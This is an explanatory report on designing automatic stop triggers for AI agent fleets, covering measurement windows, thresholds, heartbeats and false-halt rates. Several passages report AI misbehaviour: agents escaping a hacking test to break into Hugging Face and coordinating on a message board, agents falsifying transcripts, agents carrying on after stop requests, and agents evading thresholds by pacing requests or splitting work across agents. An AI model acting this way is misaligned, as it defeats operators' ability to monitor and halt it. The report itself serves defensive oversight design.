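# Automatic Termination Triggers for Autonomous AI Agents: Measurement Windows, Test Intervals and Records

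## What an automatic termination trigger is

An automatic termination trigger is a rule that stops an AI agent when a measured quantity meets a condition that people set in advance. The rule runs outside the agent, and nobody has to approve the stop when it happens. A household fuse similarly breaks a circuit when the current passes a fixed value, without anyone having to act.

An agent here is an AI model running in software that lets it take many steps and use tools without approval of each step. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent asked to repair a program may read and edit the files, run tests, download a software package and try again, for minutes or for days. Some agents also start other agents and give them part of the work. The person who set the task may look only at the result, so a fault can grow for a long time before anyone sees it.

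An operator's message telling an agent to stop works only if the model recognises it and complies. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of agents at work into tests of whether they stop on request, points out that an agent may mistake a genuine stop request for a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to redirect it. In tests of seven models, the reasons agents gave for carrying on included putting the task first. A trigger enforced from outside the agent does not depend on how the agent reads a message.

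### Sensor, logic and actuator

A trigger has three parts. The sensor measures something, such as the number of files that an agent deletes. The logic compares the measurement with a threshold, the value at which the trigger fires. The actuator stops the agent, for instance by shutting down the virtual machine in which it runs and cancelling its passwords and access keys. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the work it has started, which a later section covers. All three parts must work for the trigger to stop the agent. If each part works 99 times in 100, and they fail independently, the trigger works about 97 times in 100.

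The calculations below use a hypothetical company that runs 50 coding agents. All the agents' network traffic leaves through a gateway, a computer that checks every requested address against a list of approved ones. The gateway lets approved requests through, blocks the rest and counts each agent's blocked requests. That count is the sensor. A program on a separate machine compares each agent's count with a threshold. When a count reaches the threshold, the program sends a command to the platform that hosts the agents to shut that agent down.

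The company is invented, but the arrangement is plausible. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of approved addresses, enforced through a monitored gateway, and mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a French account of the same document, adds that operators should cut off the agent automatically and keep monitoring tools and logs out of its reach, which is why the company counts at the gateway rather than in the agent's own log.

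One blocked request means very little. A coding agent may follow a link in some documentation, or an old configuration file may name a server that isn't on the allowlist. A long run of blocked requests from one agent may mean that it is broken or is looking for a way around the network restrictions. The number of blocked requests that should trigger termination depends on the period over which the gateway counts them, so a written rule has to specify that period, among other things.

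### Stop buttons, filters and budgets

Operators of agents already use other controls that resemble a trigger and do a different job.

With a manual stop button, a person takes the place of the logic and often of the sensor. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would create a large-scale version. It would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that failed to comply, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A person can weigh circumstances that no threshold anticipates, but needs time to do so. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response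 Road Map*. It is therefore sensible for an operator to have both a manual button and an automatic trigger.

A filter blocks one action and leaves the agent running. The gateway in the example acts as a filter when it refuses a request to an unapproved address, and the agent is then free to try other addresses. This might be harmless if the filter never failed, but each attempt is another chance to find a gap in it. The trigger responds to the accumulation of attempts, which the filter does not take into account.

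Budgets cap the steps, time or money that a run may use. In *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to set a maximum duration and a maximum number of tokens (the units of text used to meter a model) before starting a long-running agent. An agent that starts other agents should pass on only what remains of its budget, or together they can exceed the original limit. Budgets are meant to avoid paying for work that never finishes. They end a run whether the agent behaved well or badly, and an agent can do a great deal of damage before reaching its limit. Budgets still offer some protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of sub-agents and their use of resources, to reduce the consequences if they stay active after their coordinating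 agent has stopped. AWS also uses "termination triggers" to mean conditions under which continuing has become pointless, but this report uses the term only in its safety sense.

### When the sensor goes silent

When the program that compares counts with the threshold receives nothing from the gateway, it may be because no agent has made a forbidden request or because the counter has crashed. To distinguish the two, engineers have the sensor send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, even when there is nothing to report. A missing heartbeat means that something in the chain is broken, and the designer has to decide in advance what happens next.

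One design halts the agents when the signal is lost, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. The other lets them continue while someone repairs the sensor. Invented figures for the 50 agents show the drawback of each. In a 30-day month, the connection to the counter drops sixteen times for one minute and four times for fifteen minutes. The third design in the table is a compromise that halts the agents only after two minutes without a signal.

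| Design | Agent halts per month | Minutes without a working trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 1,000 | 0 |
| Halt after two minutes of silence | 200 | 24 |
| Carry on | 0 | 76 |

Nearly all of the 1,000 halts in the first row would stop agents that were working as intended. Each halt interrupts work and requires a restart. A proper restart takes effort because, under the practices of October 2026, operators should first confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff who face that many pointless halts will be tempted to switch the trigger off.

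The 76 minutes in the last row are less than 0.2 percent of the month, but this is a good trade-off only if the drops happen at random. An agent that overloads the gateway or tampers with the counter causes the loss of signal just when the trigger is needed, and the monthly average is then not a useful measure of the risk. This is the best argument for halting on loss of signal. It is also an argument against a long grace period, since an agent that could cause one short gap could probably cause many.

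The US agencies lean the same way but don't quite settle the matter. According to The Vanguard USA, they call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. An operator who follows them has to decide what an outage should trigger, but the policy need not halt every agent in every outage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes time limits on the life of agents, so that an agent whose coordinator has gone shuts down by itself. A similar arrangement would work for the example fleet. Each agent's permission to run would expire after two minutes unless the logic renewed it, which it would do only while the heartbeat arrived. The agents would then stop without needing a command sent over a network that may itself have failed.

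Agents should not halt by default when interrupting a task would do more harm than leaving it unwatched, for example when an agent is halfway through moving live customer records between databases. Halting is easier to justify for coding agents that save their work often, and the 50 agents in the example halt after two minutes of silence.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The case for connecting a measurement to an automatic stop predates AI agents. In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about ten percent of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because its software kept sending unintended orders. The account here follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

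Knight had installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function, out of use since 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program and had not retested the function. So on 1 August the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, which left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

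Knight had measurements that showed a problem. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic control. If the position grew evenly and all of it went into that account, it passed the limit in less than a second.

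Senior staff noticed the position on the firm's monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise alarms. Its figures also lagged when volumes were high, which was when Knight most needed them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by hand and made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders activated the old function there as well.

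Knight also had a filter that capped the price of each order relative to the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders because they had come in before the opening. Even if it had applied, it would have let through duplicate orders at ordinary prices.

Knight had two parts of the chain, a sensor and a written limit, but no logic to compare the sensor's reading with the limit and no actuator. The firm did automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit. A trigger on the account with the $2 million limit might have had to stop far more than one router, because the account held positions from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. A false alarm on an ordinary day would therefore have been costly, though probably far less so than the $460 million loss. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its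 first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Fourteen years later, in July 2026, the runaway software was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability. The agents left their test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

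Warnings had come weeks before. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unapproved message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report OpenAI released the same day, 26 August, gives the later dates. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

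By 8 July, agents had internet access again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence that the agents were its own. Nine days had passed since the compromise began, and 23 days since the alert after which staff let the run continue.

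METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the scale of the incident by sending two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched were on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. These counts are approximate because METR's data missed a small part of the activity, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Checking OpenAI's own account was outside METR's scope, so it did not verify the dates of detection, which come from OpenAI.

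At Knight, the people who received the warnings did not read them, whereas people at OpenAI read the alert of 27 June, investigated it and decided against a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI has said that its monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and a person would still have had to act on the alert.

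OpenAI has since moved partway towards automatic stops. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages do not answer, which applies the halt-on-silence principle to people. Its stated eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. As of August 2026, the paging system and the autonomous procedures were still plans.

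A trigger would not have been certain to work. The count in the running example covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so it would miss anything an agent sent by another route. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, so a sensor that relied on the agents' own records would sometimes have used false data. There have been other incidents as well. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the true number exceeds 80.

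The company with the 50 agents has to do more than wire the gateway's count to a shutdown command. It has to decide when the trigger fires, since a threshold set too low halts agents that are working properly and one set too high lets a bad run continue. It also needs a way to check that the trigger still works months after installation. Knight had no such check for the share counter that it moved in 2005 and never retested. And if a customer or a regulator asks, the company needs proof beyond its own assurance that the trigger worked.

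## How a halt threshold is defined over a measurement window

The example company's rule is to halt an agent at 6 or more blocked requests in 15 minutes. Two engineers could program that sentence differently and get different halts from the same traffic. One might start a new count every quarter of an hour, while the other looks back 15 minutes from each new request. They might also disagree about whether an automatic retry is a new request, or whether a restarted agent begins again from zero. A complete rule has eight parts, and the company's version looks like this:

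| Part | Question | The company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What does the sensor count? | A request that the gateway blocks because the address is not on the approved list. Repeats to the same address within ten seconds count as one. |
| Statistic | How do the events become one number? | A count |
| Window | Over what span? | The last 15 minutes, recalculated at every blocked request |
| Threshold | Which value is too high? | 6 or more |
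| Persistence | How long must the value stay there? | No minimum: the trigger fires at once |
| Scope | Whose events add up? | One agent and any sub-agents it starts, during one task |
| Action | What happens? | The hosting platform shuts the agent down and cancels its access keys |
| Restart | When may it run again? | After a person has read the blocked requests and approved a restart. The count returns to zero, but the task keeps a record of its halts. |

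The ten-second clause exists because many programs retry automatically. Without it, an installer that tried an unapproved server six times would trigger a halt of a healthy agent after a single instruction.

The choice of statistic affects how easily an agent can stay below the threshold. A rate is a count divided by time, so 6 requests in 15 minutes is a rate of 24 an hour. But a threshold of 24 an hour, measured over a full hour, would allow 23 requests in one minute. A share divides blocked requests by all requests, so an agent can lower it by adding harmless ones. Six blocked requests are 50 percent of 12 requests but 1 percent of 600. A maximum, such as the size of the largest single upload, suits cases where one event can do the damage.

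A threshold limits only what happens after the agent crosses it. In *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's bill, the strictest cost limit ends a session once spending passes five cents. This blocks only later calls, so the call that crosses the limit can cost any amount. The company's rule also acts only after the agent crosses the threshold, but the sixth request does no harm if the gateway has already refused it.

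### Four kinds of window

Suppose an agent makes eight blocked requests, at 10:11, 10:12, 10:13, 10:14, 10:16, 10:17, 10:18 and 10:19. In the formulas below, N(a, b] is the number of blocked requests after time a and up to time b, and W is the window length. The threshold is 6 throughout.

| Window | Formula | Result for the eight requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | N(kW, t], where kW is the start of the current window | Counts 4, then 4. Never fires. |
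| Sliding | N(t − W, t] | Reaches 6 at 10:17 |
| Step-based | x₍ⱼ₋ₙ₊₁₎ + … + xⱼ, where xᵢ is the number of blocked requests in step i | Depends on how fast the agent works |
| Exponentially weighted | S(t) = Σ exp(−(t − tᵢ)/τ), summed over all past requests at times tᵢ | Reaches 6.2 at 10:19 |

The fixed window misses the burst because its edge falls at 10:15, in the middle of the burst. In the worst case, an agent could make ten requests in a few seconds without a halt, five just before the edge and five just after it. Fixed windows are still common because they need little memory. The program stores one number and resets it to zero at each edge. A sliding window needs the time of each recent request, but for a threshold of 6 that is a trivial amount of data, so the company has no reason to accept the fixed window's flaw.

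A step-based window covers the agent's last n steps rather than a span of time. If n is 100 and the agent takes ten steps a minute, the window covers ten minutes and the count reaches 6 at 10:17. At twenty steps a minute, the same window covers five minutes and the count never exceeds 4. An agent can empty a 15-minute window by waiting, but to empty this one it has to keep acting, for example by taking 100 harmless steps.

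In an exponentially weighted window, a request's weight decays gradually instead of dropping to zero all at once. With τ set to 15 minutes, a request counts as 1 when it happens and as 0.37 after 15 minutes. The program needs to store only the current total and the time of its last update. At each new request, it multiplies the old total by exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the time since the previous request, and adds 1. In the example, this window triggers the halt two minutes later than the sliding window, which the company uses, because by 10:17 the earlier requests have already lost part of their weight. A trigger that fires at 6.2 requests is also harder to explain to an auditor.

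Designers can apply several windows to the same events. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor that raises an agent's risk score at 20 calls to one tool within 60 seconds, at 60 calls of any kind within 60 seconds, and more sharply at 10 calls to one tool within five seconds. The five-second window detects a tight loop almost at once, and the 60-second windows detect slower but still excessive activity. These thresholds are defaults, and the monitor combines the score with other evidence, so reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop anything.

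### Published rules for agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a rule much like the company's. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and calls in a person after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software terminates the process instead.

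Each limit covers cases the other misses. A single permitted action breaks a run of blocked ones, so without the limit of 20, an agent could repeat a cycle of two forbidden actions and one harmless one forever. But the limit of 20 counts every block in the session, so a long session can reach it through mistaken blocks alone. Anthropic found that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions.

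AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* gives "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes" as an example of a clear condition, but it could mean either that the average over 15 minutes is above 50 percent or that the rate stays above 50 percent for the full 15 minutes. If 80 percent of actions fail for ten minutes and none fail in the next five, the average under steady traffic is 53 percent, which meets the condition on the first reading but not the second. The first reading can also trigger sooner. If every action suddenly starts to fail, the 15-minute average passes 50 percent after seven and a half minutes, while the second reading requires the full 15.

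The AWS wording also leaves out the scope, which could be one agent or all of them, and sets no minimum number of actions. Human operators use the condition to decide when to switch to manual procedures, and they can see when "50 percent" means one failure out of two. The gaps would do more harm in an automatic trigger, which would halt agents without that check.

Google advises against requiring a condition to persist before an alert fires, at least for alerts about its services. A timer that requires ten consecutive bad minutes restarts whenever the measurement briefly recovers. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets off such an alert. Agents often work in bursts, so a halt trigger could easily miss their failures in the same way. The company's rule therefore has no persistence requirement.

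ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' IT and customer requests, sells a feature that it calls a kill switch. Its documentation uses "trigger" for the condition that starts an agent, such as the arrival of a new support ticket, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here. A badly written start condition can match the same ticket again and again, and the customer pays for each run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) gives the default limits:

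- the same record starts the agent 5 times within 24 hours
- this happens to at least 25 different records
- it happens on three days in a row

The rule is unusually complete, so we can work out what it lets through. The software disables the start condition only after at least 375 runs (5 runs per record × 25 records × 3 consecutive days). Twenty-four records could each start the agent a thousand times a day without triggering the rule, because it requires 25. A single day below the thresholds interrupts the three-day sequence. The program that checks the limits runs only once a day, so it could not react within minutes at any threshold. By default, it only sends warning e-mails, and an administrator must switch it to "enforce" before it disables anything.

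Waiting for a third day is reasonable for a rule meant to prevent pointless charges, because the customer can afford a few days of wasted runs and a wrong shutdown would interrupt useful work. But the rule would be a poor model for a safety trigger. The July break-in at Hugging Face took about three days, so a rule that waits for a third day would have fired after most of the damage was done.

### The share-price rule

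US stock exchanges have long used a numerical rule, the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, to stop trading automatically. The plan is meant to deal with sudden price swings like those of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. The SEC approved it on a trial basis in 2012 and permanently in 2019. This description follows the LULD Operating Committee, which administers the plan.

The rule sets a reference price by averaging the prices of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. Shares of large companies priced above $3 may trade only within 5 percent of that reference price, or within 10 percent in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. A reference price of $25 therefore usually gives a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. If traders buy or withdraw all the offers at that price before the 15 seconds end, trading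 continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

The plan contains all eight parts. The statistic is an average, the window is five minutes, the scope is one share, and the condition must persist for 15 seconds. The plan also combines a filter with a trigger. The band blocks single trades at extreme prices, and trading pauses only when the market stays at the edge of the band. Trading restarts on a timer, which works for shares because traders use the pause to reconsider. An agent that has been making forbidden requests won't necessarily behave better after five minutes, so the company asks a person to approve the restart.

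The threshold in this rule moves because the reference price follows recent trades. A share that fell by a steady 1 percent a minute would therefore stay inside its band while losing about 45 percent of its value in an hour. This is acceptable in a market, where a slow fall may reflect real news, and in its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* the LULD Operating Committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands. A moving threshold would be a serious flaw in a rule for agents. If the company halted an agent only when its blocked requests rose well above its own recent average, an agent whose attempts grew slowly would raise its own limit, which cannot happen with a fixed threshold such as 6.

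### Long and short windows together

An agent that knew the company's rule could make five blocked requests every 15 minutes, or 480 a day, and never reach the threshold. Adding a second, longer window is a better fix than lowering the threshold, which would halt more healthy agents. Google's rules for alerts show how to set several windows on a common scale.

Google starts from a target, for example that 99.9 percent of requests to a service succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by 0.1 percent, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google suggests alerting an engineer when a service uses 2 percent of its budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, and so the burn rate must be

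0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4

which corresponds to an error rate of 1.44 percent. For slower problems Google suggests an alert at 5 percent of the budget in six hours, and 0.05 × 720 / 6 gives a burn rate of 6. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same numbers for the company's monitoring software.

Each of these windows is paired with a shorter one, one-twelfth as long. The one-hour alert fires only if the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The short window shows whether the problem is still going on. After ten minutes of heavy errors, the one-hour average stays high for most of the next hour, so an alert based on it alone would keep firing long after the repair. Adding the five-minute window makes the alert stop about five minutes after the errors do.

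These rules only alert people, and they would need changes to work as a halt trigger. A halted agent makes no more requests, so a trigger doesn't need the short window to silence an alarm, but the window can help after a restart. If the company added a limit of 60 blocked requests in 24 hours, an agent making five every 15 minutes would reach it within three hours. When a person approved a restart, those 60 requests would still be in the window and the trigger would fire again immediately. Also requiring at least one blocked request in the last two hours wouldn't prevent this if the review took less than two hours. It's simpler to count only blocked requests made since the restart and leave the older ones in the task's record.

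Google also describes a rule that can never fire. The rule requires a burn rate above 14.4, but if the target is only 90 percent, a complete failure has a burn rate of 10. Anyone writing a trigger should check that its threshold can be reached. For example, a threshold of 6 can never be reached if the platform replaces every agent after a few requests and restarts the count.

### Missing and late data

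When data is missing because nobody has traded for five minutes, the share-price rule keeps the previous reference price. It also needs a reference price to start the day. Pauses fell by more than 75 percent when the exchanges changed how they set this first price for shares that do not trade in the opening auction, according to Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*. The eliminated pauses had come mostly from the starting price, which was set before any trading data came in, rather than from the percentages or the five-minute window.

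Keeping the old value is dangerous in a trigger because a count of zero would stay at zero for as long as the sensor was broken. Claude Code takes the stricter approach and denies an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Denying a single action causes little disruption. For a whole fleet, the company chose the compromise described earlier and halts the agents after two minutes without a heartbeat.

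Shorter gaps still leave holes in the count. If the gateway reports "2 blocked requests this minute" and the message is lost, the count will omit those two requests. The gateway should instead report a running total for each agent. When the connection returns, the logic subtracts the last total it received from the new one and recovers the number of missing requests, though not their exact times. It can place them all at the latest possible moment, which errs towards halting. If the gateway has crashed and its total has reset to zero, the subtraction is invalid, and the logic should treat the count as unknown.

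Late records can cause a trigger to halt a healthy agent or miss one that exceeds the threshold. Suppose a healthy agent makes one blocked request every five minutes, so that no 15-minute window contains more than three. If the log arrives in one batch after 40 minutes and the logic uses arrival times, it counts eight requests at once and halts the agent. Suppose another agent makes six blocked requests in two minutes, and its log arrives 20 minutes later. If the logic uses request times but discards everything older than 15 minutes, the trigger never fires.

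The company's logic uses the gateway's time stamps, keeps records for an hour and recalculates past windows when a late record arrives, because a halt 20 minutes late is better than none. The heartbeat should travel through the same queue as the counts. If it took a separate route, it could arrive on time while the counts were stuck, and an overloaded log would look like a quiet fleet. Knight Capital's monitoring screen had a similar weakness, as its figures lagged when trading was heaviest.

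### Percentages of very few events

An error rate is unreliable when it is based on only a few events. In Google's example, a service receives ten requests an hour, so a single failure produces an hourly error rate of 10 percent. Against a 99.9 percent target, that is a burn rate of 100 (Google's text has 1,000, apparently a slip), and it triggers an alert at once. Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* also warns that short windows can become too sensitive when traffic is low. An agent's error rate has the same problem at night, when the only action in a 15-minute window may fail.

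The obvious repair is a minimum, such as "more than half of at least 20 requests". This creates a new gap, since an agent that makes 19 requests, all of them forbidden, stays below the minimum. *Persistent Billable State* avoids the gap by combining a percentage with an absolute limit. Its rule watches how much text an agent sends to the model, measured in tokens. If p₁ is the size of the first prompt and Δp is the growth from one turn to the next, the strictest version of the rule fires when

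Δp > 5,000, or (Δp / p₁ > 2 and Δp > 2,000).

Growth of 900 tokens in one turn quadruples a first prompt of 300 tokens, but it does not trigger the rule because 900 tokens are too few to matter. A first prompt of 1,500 tokens that grows by 3,200 meets both conditions in the brackets. Growth of more than 5,000 tokens is enough by itself, whatever the size of the first prompt. The rule compares growth with the first prompt rather than the recent average, so gradual growth does not raise the limit.

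Stock exchanges will soon have to handle overnight trading, when so few people trade that a five-minute average price might rest on one sale or none. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out a different rule for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to use from 6 December 2026. The rule replaces the moving average with two fixed prices, the official close and the last regular-sized sale before 7:45 p.m. A share may trade from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. If it closes at $50 and its last such sale is at $52, it may trade between $40 and $62.40. Reaching either limit doesn't trigger an automatic pause, although the exchange can still order a halt. The exchanges have therefore given up some automation for the hours when the data is too thin to support it. The company's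 rule needs no such change because it counts blocked requests, and a count of six is equally reliable at any hour.

### Restarts that reset the count

In ServiceNow's product, re-enabling a disabled start condition resets it to day 1. An administrator who does this without fixing the fault allows up to three more days of runaway activity, and can repeat the mistake indefinitely. Per-session counts have the same weakness. Claude Code's limits of 3 and 20 apply within one session, as do ClawSentry's frequency rules.

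The risk is greatest when software restarts the agent. Many hosting platforms treat a stopped program as crashed and automatically replace it. If a halted agent came back after one minute each time and took another minute to make six blocked requests, it would make 180 blocked requests an hour. The trigger would fire correctly 30 times in that hour without solving the underlying problem.

The company prevents this in two ways. The platform must get a person's approval before restarting an agent that the trigger has halted, and halts are recorded under the task rather than the agent. If a second agent takes over the task and also reaches the threshold within 24 hours, the task ends. When two agents fail in the same way, it suggests that something in the task is causing the failure, perhaps an instruction that an attacker has planted in one of the files.

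Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a similar limit for agents that manage servers. The limit applies to the object being repaired, so an agent that repeatedly fails to fix the same program must hand the problem to a person. This would stop an agent from restarting a program over and over when the cause is a broken database elsewhere. Podala Narasimha does not specify how many failed attempts trigger the handoff and has not yet tested the proposal.

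### Work spread over many agents

Fifty agents that each make five blocked requests every 15 minutes produce 250 in total, or 24,000 a day, without any of them reaching its limit. This can happen without the agents conspiring, for example if one agent divides a forbidden task among others and each does only a small part. The company's rule blocks the simplest way around the limit by adding sub-agents' requests to those of the agent that started them, but agents with separate tasks can still affect one another through shared files or messages. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents on the message board each sent an average of about ten messages and files a day, too few to exceed most individual limits.

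A fleet-wide limit counts the events of all agents together. Halting the whole fleet when it reaches the limit is drastic, since stopping 50 agents interrupts 50 pieces of work, so it makes sense to begin with something milder. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a tiered system of this kind, called circuit breakers. The paper addresses the risk that dangerous capabilities could emerge from many agents working together even if no single agent has them. It proposes that agents deal with one another in a controlled market that can slow or stop activity when certain measurements rise too fast, such as the number of transactions between agents, one group's share of the computing resources, or the rate at which agents create new tools.

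In the lower tiers, the market would charge particular agents more for each transaction or limit how often they may use a service. At the top, it would pause all non-essential activity. Every halt would go to overseers for analysis, and full operation would resume only after they had classified the problem and, where necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds or windows, and they have not tried the scheme on real agents. It is a design for a future market, but the tiers would work just as well in a single company. For the example fleet they might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

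| Blocked requests in 15 minutes | Action | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| 6 from one agent | Halt that agent | A person approves |
| 40 from the whole fleet | Start no new agents and limit every agent to one outside request a minute | Staff have found the cause |
| 100 from the whole fleet | Halt all agents | Staff have found the cause and checked the trigger |

Eight agents that each stay just below their own limit would reach the middle tier, and twenty would halt the fleet.

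The main drawback is that an innocent cause can affect many agents at once, just as a harmful one can. If an administrator removes a busy download server from the approved list by mistake, each agent may try it twice within minutes, which makes 100 blocked requests and stops the whole company's work. Requiring the requests to go to several different addresses before the top tier applies would prevent this false halt. However, the top tier would then also not apply to agents that had all found the same forbidden site, and in the OpenAI case the agents gathered on a single message board. The middle tier is a better safeguard because it limits what the agents can do while giving staff a little time to find out whether the cause is innocent or harmful.

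Agents that know a fleet-wide limit can also game it, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of the monitoring system from the agents. The company can do the same by storing the rule where its agents cannot access it. This protection is limited, because an agent that receives a refusal for each blocked request, and sees other agents disappear after six refusals, could work out the limit for itself.

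## Choosing the window and threshold: false halts, missed halts and delay

A low threshold causes false halts of healthy agents, while a high one causes missed halts and lengthens the detection delay, the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour until the trigger fires. To see how the company's threshold of 6 performs, consider an invented example in which a normal agent averages 2 blocked requests an hour and a misbehaving one averages 20.

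The number of requests in any one window varies by chance. If requests arrive independently of each other and at a constant average rate, that number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average for a window is μ, the probability of exactly k requests is

P(k) = exp(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

A normal agent averages 0.5 blocked requests in 15 minutes. The formula gives a probability of 61 percent for no blocked requests, 30 percent for one and 8 percent for two. The probability of six or more is 0.0014 percent, or about one window in 70,000. Fifty normal agents go through 4,800 such windows a day, so one of them reaches six about once every 15 days.

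### Three rules compared

The company could instead choose a threshold of 5, or count over an hour with a threshold of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, this comparison uses fixed windows and checks each count when the window ends.

| Rule | False halts across 50 agents | Chance of catching a misbehaving agent in one window | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in 15 minutes | 0.8 a day (302 a year) | 56% | 27 minutes |
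| 6 or more in 15 minutes | one in 15 days (25 a year) | 38% | 39 minutes |
| 10 or more in one hour | one in 18 days (20 a year) | 99.5% | 60 minutes |

The delays are calculated for misbehaviour that begins at the start of a window. The second rule has a 38 percent chance of halting the agent in each window, so it takes 2.6 windows on average, or 39 minutes. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 adds 12 minutes to the delay and cuts false halts to a twelfth.

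The 15-minute rule has only a 38 percent chance of catching the agent in any one window, but there are four windows in an hour, and the chance of missing the agent in all four is 14 percent. The hourly rule is more likely to catch the agent within the hour, at 99.5 percent, but the 15-minute rule is faster on average. The hourly rule can also take longer than the table shows. An agent that goes wrong at 10:45 will probably have made too few blocked requests by 11:00 to trigger a halt, and will then run until noon.

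The company's actual rule uses a sliding window, which reacts sooner but creates more chances for a false halt. Fifty normal agents make 2,400 blocked requests a day. Each request has a probability of 0.00017 of following at least five others within 15 minutes, which would give 0.41 false halts a day. One burst can include several such requests, so the true figure is slightly lower, about 0.35 a day or 127 a year. A threshold of 7 would give about 11 a year. No whole-number threshold gives the sliding window a rate near 25 false halts a year.

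### When nearly every halt is false

Suppose that one agent in the fleet misbehaves once a year. Under the fixed-window rule with a threshold of 6, the company will see about 26 halts a year, of which 25 are false. The rule wrongly triggers a halt in only one normal window in 70,000, but the fleet goes through 1.75 million windows a year and almost all of them are normal. A larger fleet would have the same proportion of false halts if real cases grew with the number of agents.

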